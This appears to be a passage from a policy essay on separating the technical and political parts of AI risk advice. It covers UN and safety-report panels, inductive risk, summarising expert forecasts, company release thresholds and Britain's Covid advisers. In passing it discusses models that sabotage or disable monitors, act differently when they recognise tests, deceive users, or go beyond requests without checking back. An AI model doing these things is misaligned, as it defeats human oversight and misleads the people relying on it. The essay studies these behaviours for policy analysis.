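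The panel is more clearly independent of governments. Its members have promised not to take instructions from any government, and the UN University staff who help with drafting answer to the members on content. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* describes a second brief, from November, which finds that countries can benefit from AI without building the most advanced models themselves. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, its next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

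### Should governments approve the findings?

Bengio said that people who had watched governments argue over the UN climate panel's summaries had advised him to keep science and policy apart. According to Oweke, governments help define the panel's questions, review its drafts and approve its summary for policymakers, while the experts remain responsible for assessing the evidence. To approve the summary, delegates go through it line by line until they all accept it. They don't do this for the full report, which is far longer.

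Line-by-line approval mixes the technical and political phases. A delegate who asks for a milder word because the stronger one would embarrass her country is arguing from consequences, which Collins and Evans don't allow in the technical phase. The scientists who wrote the report are in the room and can resist a sentence that contradicts it, so governments have more influence over what the summary leaves out than over what it says. In Berlin in 2014, for example, governments removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, although the figures stayed in the full report.

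But approval also benefits the public, because a minister whose delegation has accepted a sentence can't easily claim later that scientists are divided about it. Neither the UN's AI panel nor the International AI Safety Report can offer this. The government has accepted a description of the science and remains free to choose its policy, much as Weinel's minimal default position requires. It can still choose to do nothing, and one reporter at the AI launch said that the climate panel had spent years explaining the science and "it didn't work".

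Governments could make the same commitment without editing the report. The scientists would publish first, and each government would then have, say, three months to state which findings it accepted and why it rejected the others. A government that disliked a finding would have to reject it in its own name instead of softening its wording for everyone. This would also be faster than the climate panel's process, whose full cycle takes six or seven years.

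At present no government has to reply to the UN's AI panel. The co-chairs present the annual report at the Global Dialogue and may take questions from the General Assembly up to twice a year, so governments at least have to hear from them. After the second Dialogue, governments are supposed to agree "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI. Under the resolution, the negotiators are to take into account summaries of earlier Dialogues and contributions from other interested parties, but the resolution doesn't name the panel's report. The panel therefore fails the test of whether politicians must acknowledge its findings, though less badly than the International AI Safety Report.

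While governments were still designing the panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that an advisory council approve the final report by consensus if possible, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. This would stop a few members from blocking a finding. But the council would have to publish its votes for readers to know whether approval was unanimous or a third of the members had voted against. Even then, the votes would measure agreement within the council rather than among the experts.

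### Several bodies instead of one

The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank working with the Oxford Martin initiative, argued that no single body could meet all of governments' needs. Including more countries and interests wins political support but slows the work. Covering every topic makes a report less coherent. Relying on peer-reviewed research makes it more rigorous but excludes the newest information, which AI companies hold. Carnegie therefore wanted several complementary bodies, including a UN process that would deeply involve governments to give its conclusions political legitimacy.

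Governments set up the UN panel but did not give themselves a deep role in its work. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted a modest link between governments and the panel, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. As a result, the panel is more independent, but governments have less reason to feel bound by its findings.

The Carnegie proposal is mainly a plan for dividing up evidence synthesis, but its reasoning also supports giving consensus reporting to a separate body. A panel whose members have spent months negotiating a common text is badly placed to report how many of them disliked it. Separate bodies would also need different people and sources. Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report and co-leads the UN panel with Ressa, and the panel's preliminary report cites the 2026 Safety Report for many of its claims, including the evidence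 dilemma. Officials therefore shouldn't count agreement between the two documents as two independent confirmations.

Bommasani proposed that the NeurIPS conference should lead in forming consensus. He expected critics to say that AI researchers disagree too much and that the conference should stay out of policy, and he rejected both objections. The second seems weak, since researchers already influence policy as individuals. The first is stronger, because researchers probably could not agree on extreme risks, though they could agree on narrow matters such as which tests are easy for a model to cheat.

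NeurIPS would have the advantage of being independent of governments, but many of its participants work for AI companies. It also has few of the microbiologists and economists needed to answer questions about AI risk. Its greatest asset may be its records, which show who has published on a given topic, such as deceptive behaviour in models. The conference could send those people a short questionnaire each year. The answers would give the Owls a first approximation of the core set on each narrow question and of its opinions, without requiring respondents to agree.

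Signed statements are the quickest option because they record agreement that already exists or that a few days of drafting can produce. The Singapore Consensus of 2025, which followed a meeting of AI researchers from several countries, sets out priorities for research on AI safety. It is useful to a funder choosing projects, but like the 2023 statement on extinction risk, it doesn't show how likely its supporters think a catastrophe is.

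In Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, declared that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Like the AI company employees' call for tools to pace research, the statement endorses a policy, so a scientist could refuse to sign it without doubting the danger.

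## Whether AI risk questions divide into technical and political parts

Some questions about AI belong almost entirely to one phase of a decision. Whether a model can find unknown flaws in well-protected software is mostly a technical question, because people who disagree about everything else can run the same test and compare results. How much danger a company may impose on people who never agreed to it is mostly a political question, which testing cannot settle. But ministers more often ask whether a model is safe to release. That question is partly political, though it sounds technical, because engineers cannot answer it without deciding how much danger is acceptable.

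Birch (2021), in *Science and policy in extremis*, calls such judgements "mixed", because they involve values but also depend closely on scientific facts. Birch, a philosopher, read the minutes of SAGE, Britain's main scientific advisory group on Covid-19, and found two bad ways of dealing with them. In late February 2020 SAGE wrote that it was "a political decision" whether to start with strict measures and relax them or start with a few and add more. But the answer also depended on how the virus would spread under each plan, which ministers couldn't work out for themselves. A week later SAGE made the opposite mistake when it wrote that "the science supports" isolating cases together with their families, which favoured one policy without openly recommending it.

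It would have been better to divide the question into technical and political parts. SAGE could have estimated how much illness there would be and how long the restrictions would last under each plan, and ministers could have said which plan they preferred. The table divides some questions about AI in the same way.

| Question | What specialists can report | What citizens and politicians must decide |
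| --- | --- | --- |
| Can the model find and exploit unknown software flaws? | How often it succeeds, with which tools and how much help | Which systems matter enough to test |
| Does the model behave differently when it recognises a test? | How often, and in which tests | How much of this to tolerate |
| Is the model safe to release? | Likely harms and benefits, with and without safeguards | How much harm is acceptable, and to whom |
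| Should a company delay training its next model? | What safety work the delay would allow, and what rivals would probably do | How much the delay is worth |
| How much risk may a company impose on outsiders? | How large the risk is | Nearly everything else |

Every row has something in both columns, so questions are technical or political only by degree. Birch distinguishes "normatively light" advice, which recommends no policy, from "normatively heavy" advice, which does. Even light advice involves some values, because advisers have to choose which options to mention, and a minister is unlikely to pick one that nobody mentioned.

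### Words that carry values

The question of whether a model is safe to release is hard to split into technical and political parts, partly because "safe" includes a judgment about how much risk is acceptable. A bridge is safe if its chance of collapsing is low enough to accept, so two engineers can agree on that chance and still disagree about whether the bridge is safe.

"Risk" has a similar problem, because calling an outcome a risk implies that it is bad. If AI did most office work, some people would consider it a disaster and others would welcome the free time. "Harm" has the same problem. Suppose a lonely man talks to a chatbot every evening and gradually stops seeing his neighbours. Researchers counting the people harmed by chatbots have to decide whether to include him, and he might disagree with their decision.

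Philosophers have used such words to argue against the value-free ideal, which holds that moral and political values should play no part in justifying scientific findings. The philosopher Matthew Brown lists the "normative weight" of many scientific concepts among the standard arguments against the ideal.

In AI research, less obvious words can also express value judgments. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards after failing to rule out, in tests, that the models would "meaningfully" help novices develop biological weapons. Suppose a model raised a novice's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Two companies could publish opposite conclusions from the same experiment, one calling the help meaningful because the chance had doubled and the other disagreeing because the novice would still almost certainly fail.

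The obvious remedy is to define "meaningful" before anyone runs the experiment. If a government defines "meaningful" help as help that at least doubles a novice's success rate, biologists can test for that whether or not they like the definition. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science‑Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, recommends something like this. Values determine which questions are significant and which evidence is relevant, but it is up to society to choose those values. Carrier therefore wants advisers to state the values as separate premises, without endorsing them, and to work out several policy packages that serve different goals.

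This works well for "meaningful" and less well for "harm". A definition of harm precise enough to test, such as admission to hospital, would leave out the lonely man. People also forget definitions, so the public could easily take a finding of "no meaningful help", in the sense the government chose, to mean that there is no danger.

### Inductive risk

Even after researchers define their terms, they have to decide when they have enough evidence. The philosopher Richard Rudner gave this problem its best-known form in 1953. No amount of evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so scientists who accept one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan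 Project's scientists had wanted to be that setting off the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction. He concluded that scientists have to make value judgements as part of doing science.

The same problem comes up whenever someone tests an AI model. Evaluators might run 1,000 trials to see whether a model will sabotage the software that monitors it, see no sabotage, and want to report that the model doesn't sabotage its monitors. But if it did so in 0.3% of tasks, they would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no sabotage in 1,000 trials. At that rate, a model doing a million tasks a day would sabotage its monitors 3,000 times a day. The 1,000 clean trials might be enough evidence if each case took someone ten minutes to repair, but they would be far too few if one case could let the model escape human control.

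The arithmetic also assumes that the model behaves in ordinary use as it does in tests, which may be false if it can recognise tests. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar warning that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied to Rudner that scientists should say how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do about it. A hobbyist and a hospital might use the same test result but need different degrees of confidence in it, so the evaluators can't choose a single threshold that suits both.

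This reply would suit the Owls well. The technical phase would produce a probability and the political phase would set the threshold for acting on it, much as Weinel wanted politicians to choose a cut-off before the experts report.

Rudner argued that scientists who state that a hypothesis has a probability of 2% are accepting another hypothesis, that the evidence supports 2%, and so must still decide whether they are sure enough. This isn't very convincing, since a forecaster can be 2% confident of rain without accepting a further hypothesis about that confidence.

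Heather Douglas's version of the argument is stronger because it concerns the choices researchers make before they reach a probability. They choose which tests to run, how to classify ambiguous results and which statistical model to use, and any of these choices can lead to error. In the sabotage example, if a transcript showed a model switching off a monitor while fixing an unrelated fault, one reader might record sabotage and another an accident. Readers who worry more about missing a dangerous model will record more sabotage, so their worry will affect the probability before any politician sees it.

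Gregor Betz tries to defend the value-free ideal without relying on precise probabilities. He suggests that advisers weaken their claims until hardly any uncertainty remains, for example by stating an assumption at the start. The evaluators could say that *if* ordinary tasks resemble the tests, sabotage probably occurs in fewer than 0.3% of them. Betz thinks that hedging can make some claims about as certain as the fact that Africa is larger than Australia, so advisers don't need to weigh the consequences of being wrong about them.

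Betz's main example is the UN climate panel. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* replies that the panel still has to "translate" claims, and that the argument from inductive risk applies to its work even if one refines Betz's position.

Hedging also makes a claim less important, which Evans explains with a case from Trevor Pinch's research on solar neutrinos. Physicists could report that their detector contained a radioactive form of argon, or that they had observed neutrinos from the sun. The argon report would cause little argument because its claim is modest, but it is also less important than the neutrino report, which is harder to defend.

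A cautious AI evaluator can report that a model disabled a simulated monitor in 12 of 100 runs. Hardly anyone will dispute this, but a minister wants to know whether the model might do the same at a power station. If the evaluator won't say, the minister or a journalist will guess, and they know less than the evaluator does. Even with Betz's method, the evaluator must choose how far to go beyond the safest statement, and that depends on whether it is worse to mislead the minister or to leave the minister uninformed.

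None of this defeats the distinction between the phases. Douglas separates two roles that values can play. In a direct role, they are reasons to accept a claim, as when a researcher denies that a model is dangerous because the truth would hurt sales. In an indirect role, they only affect how much evidence someone requires. Collins and Evans's ban on arguing from consequences targets the direct role, and they never claimed that the technical phase would be free of values. But they say too little about the indirect role. Evaluators who require strong evidence of danger because they fear raising a false alarm may be following every norm on Collins and Evans's list, but they will still have made part of the minister's decision.

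There is also a democratic reason to keep such values to a minimum. *Du Bois' Democratic Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (Bright 2017) attributes it to W.E.B. Du Bois, the American sociologist and civil rights campaigner. Du Bois thought scientists had to pursue only truth in their research for the public to trust it and for the people best placed to use the results to be able to do so. An evaluator who quietly doubles an estimate out of caution makes it less useful to a government that wants to add its own margin of caution.

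Most philosophers who specialise in the subject reject the value-free ideal. Some of them call this a consensus, but Brown points out that it is incomplete, and a few still think Jeffrey was right. The Owls would report that "most" specialists reject the ideal, and would also describe the minority view.

### Five experts and a threshold

An example with invented numbers shows where these choices arise. Suppose a government is considering a restriction on AI models that would cost £1 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster costing £200 billion. If the disaster's probability without the restriction is *p*, doing nothing has an expected cost of £200 billion × *p*. The restriction is worth its cost when this exceeds £1 billion, so *p* must be above 0.5%.

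The government asks five experts for the probability, and they answer 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.4%, 2% and 10%. It should wait if it uses the median, or middle answer, which is 0.4%, but act if it uses the mean, which is 2.56%.

Then someone notices that the list left out a sixth expert, who says 2%. The median of an even number of answers is halfway between the middle two, so it jumps to 1.2%, and now the median says act too. The results depend on how one summarises the answers:

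| Summary | Five experts | Six experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 0.4%: wait | 1.2%: act |
| Mean | 2.56%: act | 2.47%: act |
| Mean without the highest and lowest answers | 0.9%: act | 1.18%: act |
| Experts above the 0.5% threshold | 2 of 5: wait | 3 of 6: tie |

"Experts put the risk at 0.4%" and "experts put the risk at about 2.6%" would both be defensible headlines, even if all six experts were honest and competent. The official who prepared the summary might never have noticed making a choice.

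One argument for the mean is technical. If the minister thinks each of the five experts is equally likely to be right, the probability of disaster is the mean of their estimates. The fifth expert alone contributes a fifth of 10%, or 2%, which is four times the threshold. The median describes a typical expert but doesn't reflect how worried the most worried ones are. It would still be 0.4% if the fifth expert had said 90%.

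The mean depends heavily on one person, who supplies more than three-quarters of the total and may have misread the question. The Owls could check how much this matters by leaving out each expert in turn. Without that person, the mean is 0.7%, which is still above the threshold, and leaving out anyone else raises the mean. The Owls could then tell a minister something more informative than either average, that the case for acting doesn't depend on a single alarmed expert but does depend on at least one of the two most worried being worth listening to.

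The Owls can publish all the answers and the reasons behind them, especially the reasons of the expert who said 10%. They can also say publicly whether the sixth expert is in the core set. But anyone who already knows the answers can see that adding this expert changes the median, so the Owls should settle the list before they ask the experts.

The 200 is partly a forecast of deaths and damage, which specialists can help with, and partly a political judgment about how much preventing a death is worth and how that compares with slower medical research or lost sales. If the figure were 300 instead, the threshold would fall to 0.33%, and even the original median would be high enough to justify acting. The people who bear the loss of 1 may also not be the people who would suffer the 200. A restriction might cost an AI company's customers money and protect people in another country, and simply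 adding up the losses and benefits ignores that they fall on different people.

Bradley and Roussos found that during the pandemic the British government was not open about the value it put on reducing people's risk of death, although any such figure would have greatly affected policy. A minister who kept the 200 secret would be doing the same, and nobody outside would understand the decision even if the experts' answers were entirely public.

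The choice between the mean and the median is partly technical and partly political. The Owls can explain what each summary assumes, but a government that saw all the results first could pick whichever favoured its policy. It should choose the rule before it sees the results, as it should with the standard of certainty. If it hasn't, and the two rules lead to different conclusions, the Owls should report that the experts' answers don't settle the matter.

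The example also assumed the restriction would certainly work. If it only halved the chance of disaster, the threshold would double to 1%. Whether a restriction works is a technical question, but the answer may depend on how strictly the government plans to enforce it, which the experts would have to ask before they could finish their estimate.

### The choice of scope

Someone also decides which risks experts will study. The 2025 International AI Safety Report covered bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues left these out of the 2026 edition to concentrate on "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They disclose the change in a footnote.

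Bengio gives two reasons in the foreword for narrowing the report. Careful analysis is especially valuable at the frontier, where uncertainty is high, and a narrower report would complement other efforts such as the UN's scientific panel. Both reasons are sensible. A report that covers everything is likely to cover much of it badly, and copyright is at least as much a matter for lawyers as for computer scientists.

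But neither reason is purely technical. Specialists can say where uncertainty is greatest, but not which uncertainties are most worth reducing. A woman wrongly denied a loan by an AI system may care much more about bias than about whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. The definition doesn't clearly exclude her complaint, since the newest models can also be biased. The UN panel also wasn't ready to take over the subjects the report dropped, because it had not yet met when the 2026 edition came out in February.

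The edition contains a disagreement about scope. In a foreword, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister whose country was about to host the next AI summit, writes that for India and the Global South, AI safety is "closely tied to inclusion". He also calls for fair access to computing power and data. Most of the report's chapters on risk cover quite different subjects. Vaishnaw seems to use "safety" in a broader sense than the report's writers do.

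Bengio says the change followed "extensive consultation", which is better than deciding alone. But in Collins and Evans's scheme, framing a question belongs to the political phase, so advisers who consult people and then choose for themselves are still doing politicians' work. Governments could publish a short mandate before each edition, listing the subjects they want covered and their reasons. The writers could reply that a subject has too little research to review, and governments could then decide whether to fund more.

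Narrowing the scope also affects how officials should read the findings, as it did when SAGE considered only public health. The 2026 edition mentions AI's benefits but concentrates on risks, so an official can't use it alone to decide whether a restriction's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. In the example of the five experts, it would help with the 10% and the 200 but much less with the 1.

### Thresholds that companies set

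Collins and Evans assume that a government will make the final decision. In AI, companies often make it. They choose which dangers to test for, which results count as worrying and how to respond.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cybersecurity capabilities in its upcoming Astra model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this led the company to expand its tests and pause internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. "Cannot rule out" is a cautious standard of proof, based on the judgement that missing a dangerous ability is worse than guarding against one that isn't there. Someone at OpenAI had to make that judgement, as Rudner described.

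A month later OpenAI had concluded that the model, GPT-6 Astra, did reach the Critical level, and released it anyway with stronger protections. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Outside experts could test most of that description, but not whether the remaining danger was worth accepting.

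Later in September OpenAI made the opposite decision about its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and shelved it. The company had planned to release the model in October, but researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

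How often the model deceived people is a technical question once someone has defined deception, but how much deception is too much is not. The two decisions could well be consistent, since filters may stop outsiders from misusing a model's hacking skills but do less about a model that misleads its own users. That would be a good reason, and specialists could judge it if they had the results. But OpenAI set the threshold itself and could lower it for the next model.

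Few people will object when a company holds back a model it considers deceptive. The public benefited from OpenAI's caution, if the tests were right, but had no more say in that decision than in the release of GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic has made similar choices. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that risk prevention needed time to keep up with capabilities. In a second essay in November, he disclosed that Anthropic had itself delayed a training run, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security" before training its next models, and therefore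 put off the run by at least six weeks. No incident had prompted this. Specialists could work out what Anthropic might fix in six weeks, but whether those fixes justify the delay depends on what one thinks of the risks, of China and of patients waiting for cures. Amodei discusses all three, but the head of an AI company has no special authority on any of them.

The second essay also shows how a technical disagreement can hide a political one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that nobody can reduce the risks of AI to zero but that the right choices can make them "very small". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement. They probably disagree about how hard it is to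 make AI safe, but neither gives a number for "very small". If Amodei meant one in a hundred and Lifland meant one in a million, both could be right about how long it would take.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) takes Amodei to mean that companies can reduce the risks to "acceptable levels". The paraphrase is natural, but it changes the claim, because Amodei's "very small" describes a probability, however vaguely, while "acceptable" implies that someone has accepted the risk. Mowshowitz evidently has not accepted it himself, since he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate.

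Amodei adds that if Anthropic ever stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop". This puts the burden of proof on the pessimists, because the company keeps working until it is convinced that it can't build AI safely. Bengio told the UN Security Council nearly the opposite, that developers should have to convince independent experts before they train or deploy a system. Amodei and Bengio could agree on every probability and still recommend opposite policies whenever the evidence was unclear. The choice between these defaults may matter more than any single threshold, and it belongs to the political phase.

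It is hard to say where the political phase now takes place. Both phases can occur inside one company, but the political phase has to follow democratic norms. A company's executives answer to its owners, and the people who bear the risk can't vote them out. When OpenAI set its bar for GPT-6.1 Astra, its researchers may have acted scientifically and its managers responsibly, but Collins and Evans would not call any part of that process a political phase.

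Companies in other industries also decide how much risk to impose on strangers. A carmaker, for instance, chooses how thick to make a door, but under safety rules and liability laws that legislators can change. A company's risk threshold is less troubling if a legislature has set a limit and left the company to decide within it.

Amodei wants legislation too. His outline includes risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, and rules on the pace of frontier development. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei adds that states should mostly be free to set stricter rules than the federal government, and that complying with a law should not protect a company from being sued. Courts would then decide whether the company had taken reasonable care. This would give the public another say in how much risk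 is acceptable, though only after someone has been harmed.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that companies should shape these rules at all. He was responding to Amodei's first essay, which compared evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf, who studies political communication, points out that bank supervisors are there because governments require it. Evaluators whom companies admit voluntarily would work beside far better-paid employees and might soon apply for jobs like theirs. Amodei's second essay partly answers the objection by making such evaluators a principle for legislation, but a law alone wouldn't close the pay gap.

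Karpf's objection is mainly about checking what companies report. If only the company may set the standard for its model, even perfectly independent evaluators could establish only that the model had met that standard.

### Which questions can be separated

Technical and political questions are easiest to separate when the technical question is a narrow one about what a model can do and someone has defined the terms. Experts can measure how often a model exploits software flaws or how much it helps novices in a laboratory, and governments with very different politics could use the same result. Some purely political questions can also be separated, such as who should compensate the victims of an AI agent's mistake, once investigators have established what happened.

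Decisions about releasing models need repeated exchange between governments and evaluators. A government might begin by forbidding the release of any model that deceives users in more than one task in a thousand. Evaluators might answer that they can't measure this reliably because the model can detect their tests, and that the most common deceptions are trivial. The government might then set a stricter limit for serious deceptions and pay for better tests. After a few rounds, each side would know what it had decided and why. Defining harm and setting the scope of scientific reports also need repeated exchange, because mistakes often become visible only when somebody tries to use the definition or report.

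Loss of control is harder to divide into technical and political parts. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what people do. If so, experts can't state the risk without assuming a policy, but politicians want to know the risk before they choose one. Estimates for each policy help, and the Forecasting Research Institute's slow and rapid scenarios are a start. But its forecasters also disagreed about how governments would respond to smaller disasters, so they were partly predicting what the people they were meant to advise would do. A forecast that the risk is low because governments will intervene may also make ministers feel less need to act.

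The losses are no easier to fix in advance. The example of the five experts set the loss from a disaster at 200, but there is no comparable figure for human extinction. People who count all the future generations it would prevent may favour almost any precaution, however unlikely the disaster, while people who count only those now alive will arrive at a much smaller loss. Experts who disagree about this may also disagree about how much evidence is enough, and an outsider will struggle to tell these two disagreements apart. The Owls could ask them what probability of disaster would change their minds about a particular restriction. Two experts who gave the same probability of disaster but different thresholds would be disagreeing about politics.

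## Giving advice before the evidence is settled

Even when officials have divided a question well, they may have to act before specialists can answer the technical part. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. Their 2026 International AI Safety Report warns that governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. In the 2025 edition, Bengio put the danger of waiting more strongly, warning that if AI capabilities leapt suddenly, it might be too late to reduce the risk at all.

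### How fast the evidence ages

The 2025 edition needed its Chair's note because it was already out of date when it came out in January. The writers had finished on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI had since announced early results for its o3 model. In the note, Bengio asked readers to bear in mind that AI had become more capable since the team wrote its risk assessments. He couldn't say how much the risks had changed, because nobody had published anything about how o3 performed in the real world.

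The 2026 edition came out in February and used evidence published before December 2025. METR's work gives a rough idea of how much AI systems can change after that cutoff. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace they grow by nearly half in two months and about tenfold in a year. An official who opens the 2026 edition in December 2026 is probably reading about systems with roughly a tenth of the time horizon of the newest systems then available.

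That doesn't make the current systems ten times as capable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that, for AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take them two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress is also slower on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

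The full title of METR's November post adds that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". On 14 January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) already thought this was much too low. The best model's time horizon had risen from about 5 hours to about 12, but the 95% confidence interval for the new figure ran from 5.3 hours to 66, partly because METR had few tasks left that were hard enough for the model. At the pace METR reported in November, going from 5.3 hours to 66 takes about 13 months, so the March estimate of the newest model's capabilities was uncertain by about a year of progress. METR has since added much longer tasks, but developers will presumably catch up with those too.

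### Britain's advisers in early 2020

Governments faced a similar problem at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when the evidence was thin and the danger was growing daily. Evans studied how Britain handled it by reading the minutes of the 18 meetings that SAGE held between 22 January and 23 March 2020, along with transcripts of the government's 10 press conferences and briefings. Evans did no interviews because the second wave had begun and taking up the advisers' time seemed indefensible. The minutes show the latest date by which the government could have known something, though ministers may have heard it informally earlier.

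Evans explains the delay by "externality", or how far a claim reaches beyond the data. A report that 13 people in Britain have tested positive has low externality, while a forecast that the epidemic will overwhelm hospitals by May has high externality, because it also depends on a model, an estimate of undetected cases and assumptions about how people will behave. Ministers mostly need claims with high externality, and scientists take longest to become confident of those.

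At the start of February, SAGE's modellers warned that accurate estimates would not be available until weeks after the virus had spread widely in Britain. In the previous two weeks, China's official count had risen from 326 cases to 23,700. On 25 February, SAGE agreed that more modelling was unlikely to change its conclusions in the short term, so the government would have to decide using existing results and other countries' experience. Two days later, it described a worst case in which 80% of people caught the virus and 1% of those died. SAGE gave only percentages, but Evans calculates that this meant about 480,000 deaths.

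For another two weeks, advisers and ministers treated weak evidence mainly as a reason to wait. On 3 March, when Britain had 51 confirmed cases, the modellers thought it highly likely that the virus was already spreading steadily. That day the prime minister launched a plan of steps the government could take "at the right time". On 5 March SAGE saw "currently no scientific grounds" for moving away from containment, which meant tracing and isolating individual cases. On 10 March it estimated that Britain had as many as 5,000 to 10,000 cases, although the official count was 373.

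SAGE's reasoning changed on 13 March, when there were 797 confirmed cases. It found no strong scientific grounds to speed up or delay household isolation and the distancing of vulnerable people. But it expected small gains from acting early, and supported household isolation as soon as practical. Evans points out that SAGE was now treating the lack of strong evidence as a reason not to wait, although it had earlier treated it as a reason not to act.

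On 16 March the modellers reported that the current plan was very unlikely to keep critical care units from being overwhelmed, and SAGE saw "clear evidence" for more distancing as soon as possible. The government introduced household isolation that day, announced on 18 March that schools would close and on 20 March that pubs would too, and told people to stay at home on 23 March. By then Britain had 6,650 confirmed cases, or 12,657 according to later official figures.

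Evans asks whether SAGE could have used the reasoning of 13 March ten days earlier. Confirmed cases rose about 130-fold between 3 and 23 March, doubling roughly every three days. More testing may explain some of that increase. But if infections were also doubling every three days, they would have grown about tenfold during a ten-day delay.

Evans concludes that the failure was mainly political. By choosing to "follow the science", the government encouraged its advisers to put certainty and consensus first, and then waited for more certainty than it could get in time. Evans thinks the government should have asked for the range of views, how confidently each was held, and the consequences of accepting each.

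SAGE's official guidance already included much of this. Advisers were supposed to say whether all, most, some or few experts agreed, and to give the sources of any disagreement. So Britain had a rule for reporting consensus before the pandemic and still didn't get the advice it needed. On 20 February, for example, SAGE had a paper showing that its modellers disagreed. Some thought sustained transmission might become established in the coming weeks, while others thought this was more likely and might already be happening. The minutes focused instead on improving surveillance, which SAGE called essential before anyone considered measures to slow the spread. The disagreement would have been more useful to a minister, because those measures would be much more urgent if the virus was already spreading.

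Evans seems slightly too kind to the advisers. A paper for the meeting of 10 March recommended against starting with the most stringent measures, because a large second wave might follow when the government lifted them. Ministers largely followed this strategy, so some of the delay came from a judgement about second waves rather than from a demand for certainty.

### Whether the advisers hid their uncertainty

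Pearce (2020), in *Trouble in the trough*, blames the advice more than Evans does. Two especially influential groups of modellers differed on how many people each infected person would infect if nobody was immune. The group at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine estimated 2.7 and thought the number could credibly be as high as 3.9. The group at Imperial College London used a range of 2.0 to 2.6, so its highest figure was below the other group's central estimate. Pearce argues that the modelling made a doubling time as short as three days credible, but advisers kept saying that cases doubled about every five days.

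John Edmunds, who belonged to both the London School group and SAGE, defended the five-day doubling time on television on 13 March. He said cases seemed to double every 2.5 days only because officials were tracing more contacts. SAGE's minutes gave a doubling time of five to six days on 16 March and three to four days a week later. If a government waits two weeks to act, infections grow about sevenfold if they double every five days, but about 25-fold if they double every three.

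Pearce explains the false precision with the "certainty trough", an idea from Donald MacKenzie's history of nuclear missile guidance. People who produce knowledge are keenly aware of its flaws, while people who use it tend to trust it more. Outsiders who distrust the institutions involved, or who favour a rival technology, trust it least. Some of SAGE's experts had two of these roles, publishing wide ranges as modellers but using a single number as advisers. In May 2020, 17 experts belonged to three or more of the advisory groups, although official guidance warned against relying too much on particular people.

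Evans replies that SAGE repeatedly mentioned the limits of the models in its documents and made clear how many people might die. Both sides seem to be right, because SAGE was open about the weakness of its models in general but much less open about the uncertainty in the doubling time. A minister who hears that models are uncertain, and then that cases double every five days, will probably plan for a doubling time of five days.

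Pearce's evidence is incomplete because the London School group published its ranges later, in an updated version of its work. The group says the update's overall conclusions were the same as those it gave the government at the time, so the advisers probably knew of the wider range in March.

The Owls might have helped with this problem in particular, because someone who had built neither model could have compared the two groups' ranges and asked why the public was hearing a single number.

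### "No consensus" as a finding and as an excuse

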